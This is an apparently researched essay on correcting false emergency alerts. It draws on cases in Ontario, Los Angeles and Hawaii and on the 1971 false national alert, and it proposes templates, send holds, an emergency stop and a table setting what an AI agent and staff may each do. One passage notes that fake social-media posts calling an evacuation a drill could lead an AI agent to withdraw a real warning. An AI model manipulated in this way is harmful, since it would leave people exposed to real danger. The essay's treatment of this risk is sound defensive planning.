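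A draft correction existed at 8:10. At 8:15 the deputy solicitor general decided to approve the wording personally, and approved it at 8:43. The minister's office then asked for a small change, and the alert went out at 9:11, an hour after the first draft. An AI agent that wrote the correction in two seconds would therefore have saved Ontario very little time. The province needed somebody on duty with clear authority to send it. Ontario has since adopted a procedure for sending an "end alert" message immediately after any error, with templates in English and French.

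Los Angeles issued its correction the fastest of the three. The Garcia report puts the correction 20 minutes after either the cancellation or the alert (its wording is ambiguous), and Fox LA's *Emergency Alert sent in error to all LA County residents* puts it about 22 minutes after the alert. The correction began "Disregard last EVACUATION WARNING. It was for the Kenneth Fire".

The word "last" in the correction was risky because several fires were burning. Somebody near the Palisades Fire might have received a genuine warning after the false one and thought the correction referred to it. Santa Monica issued its own statement that its evacuation orders and warnings had not changed. The county-wide message was also the real warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, so canceling it would have stopped delivery to anyone who entered the danger zone afterward. Sending the properly targeted warning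 before canceling the county-wide one would be safer.

### Old alerts that kept arriving

County emails and texts that ABC News obtained show that the "echoes," old alerts that kept reappearing on Los Angeles phones, confused the people running the system. *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* (Kofsky, 2025) quotes a coordinator's text to a colleague: "We didn't send anything out. Promise." The county eventually wrote to a general FCC mailbox for help. LAist reports a second false alarm at 4:24 a.m., this time without a loud follow-up message.

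The email to the FCC said that the county had no active alerts "in an effort to control this error," and that nothing had worked. Staff had apparently withdrawn real warnings during a fire emergency to stop false ones. If so, withdrawing them was potentially worse than letting the false alerts continue.

The causes that the Garcia report lists could combine. An overloaded network might make phones switch back and forth between networks, so that the same alert arrives under a new identifier and sounds again. A long-running alert gives this more time to happen. This explains duplicates of live alerts well, but it explains less well the alerts that arrived when none were active, since some part of the network must have stored or delayed those.

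An authority cannot fix the carriers' equipment, but it can help people recognize an old alert by including the date and time, which Los Angeles County has added to its message templates. Corrections need this at least as much as warnings do, because the equipment could resend them too. If a message reading "disregard last warning" arrived a day late, just after a genuine evacuation order, someone could ignore the order and die.

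### The false national alert of 1971

People also have to decide whether a correction is genuine. On February 20, 1971, an operator at the National Warning Center in Colorado used the wrong tape for a routine Saturday test and sent broadcasters an order, in the president's name, to stop normal programming. The order included that day's secret code word, "hatefulness," which stations could check against a list in a sealed envelope. The list also had a word for ending an alert, "impish."

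Flawn Williams, who was working at a small Chicago television station, opened the envelope, found that the code matched, and helped take the station off the air. What followed is a good illustration of how hard it can be to cancel an authenticated message:

- **After 17 minutes**, the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had used the wrong tape. The warning center then sent a cancellation with no code word. The station went back on the air, and only afterward did its staff realize that both messages could be fake.
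- **After 26 minutes**, the warning center sent another cancellation, this time with "hatefulness," the word for starting an alert. Williams and his colleagues began to suspect that an enemy had taken over the news wires.
- **After 40 minutes**, a cancellation arrived with "impish."

Blakemore (2017), in *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near*, reports that staff at the warning center could not find the code word and failed six times to cancel the alert. Blakemore describes widespread panic. Williams' account suggests the panic was less widespread, because fewer than half of stations checked whether the message was authentic and fewer than one in ten went off the air. Many correctly assumed it was a mistake because it arrived at the usual time for a test, but they would have assumed the same about a real attack.

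The system made it easier to issue a national emergency alert than to cancel one. The tape for a real alert apparently already carried its code, while somebody had to look up the code for cancelling it. It would have been better to keep a prepared cancellation, with its code, beside every alert tape. Dropping the code for cancellations would also have made them easier to send, but then anyone who could reach the news wires could have called off a genuine warning.

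Digital signatures solve much of this problem today, because an authority signs a cancellation with the same certificate as the alert. But the older broadcast alerts that stations relay as audio tones are still unsigned. In *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), the FCC asks whether an attacker could replay the audio of a genuine message even if the header were authenticated. If so, an attacker could replay a recorded "disregard" message during a real emergency, which is another reason for corrections to state exactly which alert they correct.

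### What false alerts do to people

In a later survey about Hawaii's missile alert, 28% of respondents said they initially believed it, 45% were unsure and 27% did not believe it. More than a quarter checked no other source. Some people doubted the alert because they heard no sirens.

Jones and Silver (2020), in *This Is Not a Drill*, studied the distress by analyzing tweets from users in Hawaii. Anxious language increased during the 38 minutes before the correction. Afterward, people who had shown little anxiety before the alert remained more anxious than usual, while those who had shown the most became calmer than they had been before it. Word choice on Twitter is a crude measure of mental health, so the study is better evidence that some people's distress outlasted the correction than of how severe it was.

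The delay also affected what people thought of the authorities. In an analysis for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Murthy and colleagues (2019) compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people mostly tried to confirm the alert and pass it on. Afterward, many expressed distrust of the authorities or complained that they had not known how to protect themselves.

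The evidence is mixed on whether people respond less to the next alert after a false one. Hara wrote that the false alert had "severely degraded" public trust, and The Conversation published a similar argument about Ontario, but neither measured later behavior. Most studies that have measured it are about weather warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents had little idea what the rate was. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998)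 likewise found that unnecessary evacuation orders had little influence on coastal residents' response to the next hurricane.

Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. None of these studies settles what happens after an operator's mistake. A missile alert sent by accident may do more damage than a warning about a storm that misses, because the forecasters were watching a real storm, while the accidental alert suggests that nobody was in control. But a single mistake may also do less damage than years of unnecessary warnings.

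Opting out is a more concrete risk, because people can turn off every type of phone alert except the National Alert. If a false alert leads 2% of a county's residents to opt out, and the river later floods a zone of 800 people, about 16 of them will get no alert on their phones, even if they trust the county again by then.

A false alert can do harm even if nobody believes it. In February 2005, a mistaken broadcast alert called for the evacuation of all of Connecticut. Residents stayed put, and most commonly changed the channel or looked for confirmation. This avoided a needless evacuation, but it suggests that people might also ignore a real order.

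### Compensating actions

Software developers have a standard method for undoing work that they can't erase. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into steps and giving each step a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. For example, if a travel agent's software books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, it might cancel the hotel and then refund the flight.

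A correction is the compensating action for a false alert, but it undoes less than a refund does for a mistaken charge. A refund goes to the account that paid and repays the full amount even if it is late. A correction goes to whoever is in the area with a working phone, so the people who obeyed a false evacuation warning are the least likely to get it, because they have left. If it is late, it does nothing for somebody who has already crashed on the way out. A mistaken correction is also more dangerous than a mistaken refund, because it can send people back into a fire.

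The method is still useful as a checklist. For the Mill Road evacuation, the county might open a shelter, make a bridge one-way and then send the warning. If the warning was wrong, staff should correct it first, then reopen the bridge in both directions, and close the shelter last. An agent could keep this list up to date as the response grows, so that staff don't forget a step such as reopening the bridge.

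### Preparing the correction first

An authority can remove the writing time by preparing a correction before it sends each alert. The difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand what the mistake will turn out to be. The county therefore needs a few approved templates, for a practice message sent live, a warning sent to the wrong area and a hazard that does not exist. The software can fill in the time and place from the outgoing alert. For Mill Road, the third might read:

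"CORRECTION, 2:31 AM. The 2:22 AM warning to leave homes near North Mill School was a mistake. There is no fire there. You do not need to leave."

This would be dangerously incomplete if the southern school were on fire. The template should have a field for the location of any real hazard, and people near the southern school should get their own warning before anyone works on the correction.

McGinnis recommended that authorities send corrections over the same systems as the false alert, along with any other available means. A social media post reaches only some of the people whose phones sounded. The correction should also cover everywhere the alert went, plus the evacuation routes and shelters, where people who obeyed it will be. The Los Angeles alert spilled over into neighboring counties. A county's IPAWS permission may not extend that far, so its plan should include asking the state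 for help. Authorities should also check that the software sends messages to every selected zone. Two days before the false alert, a county employee complained that Genasys was sending messages to only one of several selected zones, a fault that would leave most people misinformed if it affected a correction.

The software could hold each alert for 30 seconds before releasing it, as some email programs do, and let anyone on duty stop it. A silent hold would have done little in Hawaii, where the sender believed the missile was real and colleagues did not realize that the alert was live until a phone sounded. The software should therefore sound the alert on staff phones when the hold begins. This would probably have exposed the mistake in Hawaii, and perhaps the one in Ontario, where the officer recognized the error immediately after sending. In Los Angeles, it would have helped only if the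 staff alert had targeted the same area as the outgoing message, so that phones far from the fire sounded. A 30-second delay is acceptable for most evacuation alerts but too long for earthquake alerts.

Sending an alert in stages, starting with the most endangered streets, allows more time to confirm a fire and limits how many people a mistake reaches. Staging suits a large evacuation, where it also spreads out the traffic. It would not have prevented the Los Angeles error, because the first stage would have gone to the whole county as soon as the alert lost its polygon. It is also unsuitable for a missile alert, because there would be no time for a second stage.

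Anyone on duty should be able to trigger an emergency stop that prevents an agent from sending anything further. The stop should block the agent's access to the sending program, clear its queue and leave active alerts in place so that staff can decide which ones to cancel. A single button that canceled every alert would repeat what Los Angeles County seems to have done when it tried to stop the echoes.

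### Who may correct an alert

Ontario's experience suggests that corrections should need less approval than alerts. The danger is that a false correction cancels a real warning. A few symbols show how sure the sender should be. Let p be the chance that the threat is real after all, H the harm that an immediate correction prevents if the alert was false, and L the harm it causes if the alert was true. Correcting at once is worthwhile if:

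(1 − p)·H > p·L, or p < H / (H + L)

In the earlier illustration, a timely alert did 20 times as much good as a false one did harm. If a false correction undoes all of that good (L = 20) and a prompt correction prevents all of the harm (H = 1), p must be below 1/21, or about 5%. If half the harm happens before the correction arrives, H is 0.5 and the limit falls to about 2.4%.

The same numbers justify sending an alert without confirmation when the threat has more than about a 5% chance of being real. So an authority may warn people on fairly weak evidence, but it needs to be at least 95% sure the threat isn't real before it tells them to ignore the warning, even if a correction needs fewer signatures than an alert.

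Some mistakes meet that standard immediately. If a message went to 10 million people and the approved version was for a few zones, software can detect the error by comparing the two, without judging whether there is a fire. An agent could safely tell everyone outside those zones that the warning was not for them, because the warning would remain in force for people near the fire. In Los Angeles, an agent could have sent this correction within a minute or two of the cancellation.

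Deciding that a threat does not exist is much harder, and the agent that sent the alert is a poor judge of whether it does. If the agent misunderstood the callers about Mill Road, it may well interpret the next report to fit the same mistake. An attacker could also exploit an agent that readily corrects its alerts. During a real fire, a few fake posts calling the evacuation a drill might persuade the agent to withdraw the warning, and the attacker would not need to forge an approval.

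The imaginary river county might divide the authority like this:

| Action | Who may take it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back an alert that has not gone out | The agent or anyone on duty | A specific doubt |
| Correct an alert that went beyond its approved area | The agent, using a template | The sent message does not match the approved one |
| Announce that a practice message went out live | One trained person | A drill record, and no matching incident |
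| Announce that a reported threat is not real | One trained person | Direct confirmation from the source or the scene |
| Withdraw another authority's alert | Nobody in the county | A request to that authority |

Holding back an alert can cause the public to miss a real warning, so the software should immediately call a person and restart the countdown if nobody confirms the doubt. One person is enough to approve announcing a cancellation or correction, because the evidence already has to be strong and a second approver would add delay. That person should be someone on duty, since a senior official would first have to be found and briefed. In Hawaii, the watch officers could have had confirmation within three minutes of the alert, when the agency spoke to Pacific Command.

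When the evidence casts serious doubt on an alert but is too weak for a correction, the county could send an interim message, such as "We are checking the 2:22 AM evacuation warning. Keep following it until we confirm." This lets people know the county is checking the warning without telling them to go home. It also makes them a little less patient, so staff should send it only if they expect the check to take more than a few minutes.
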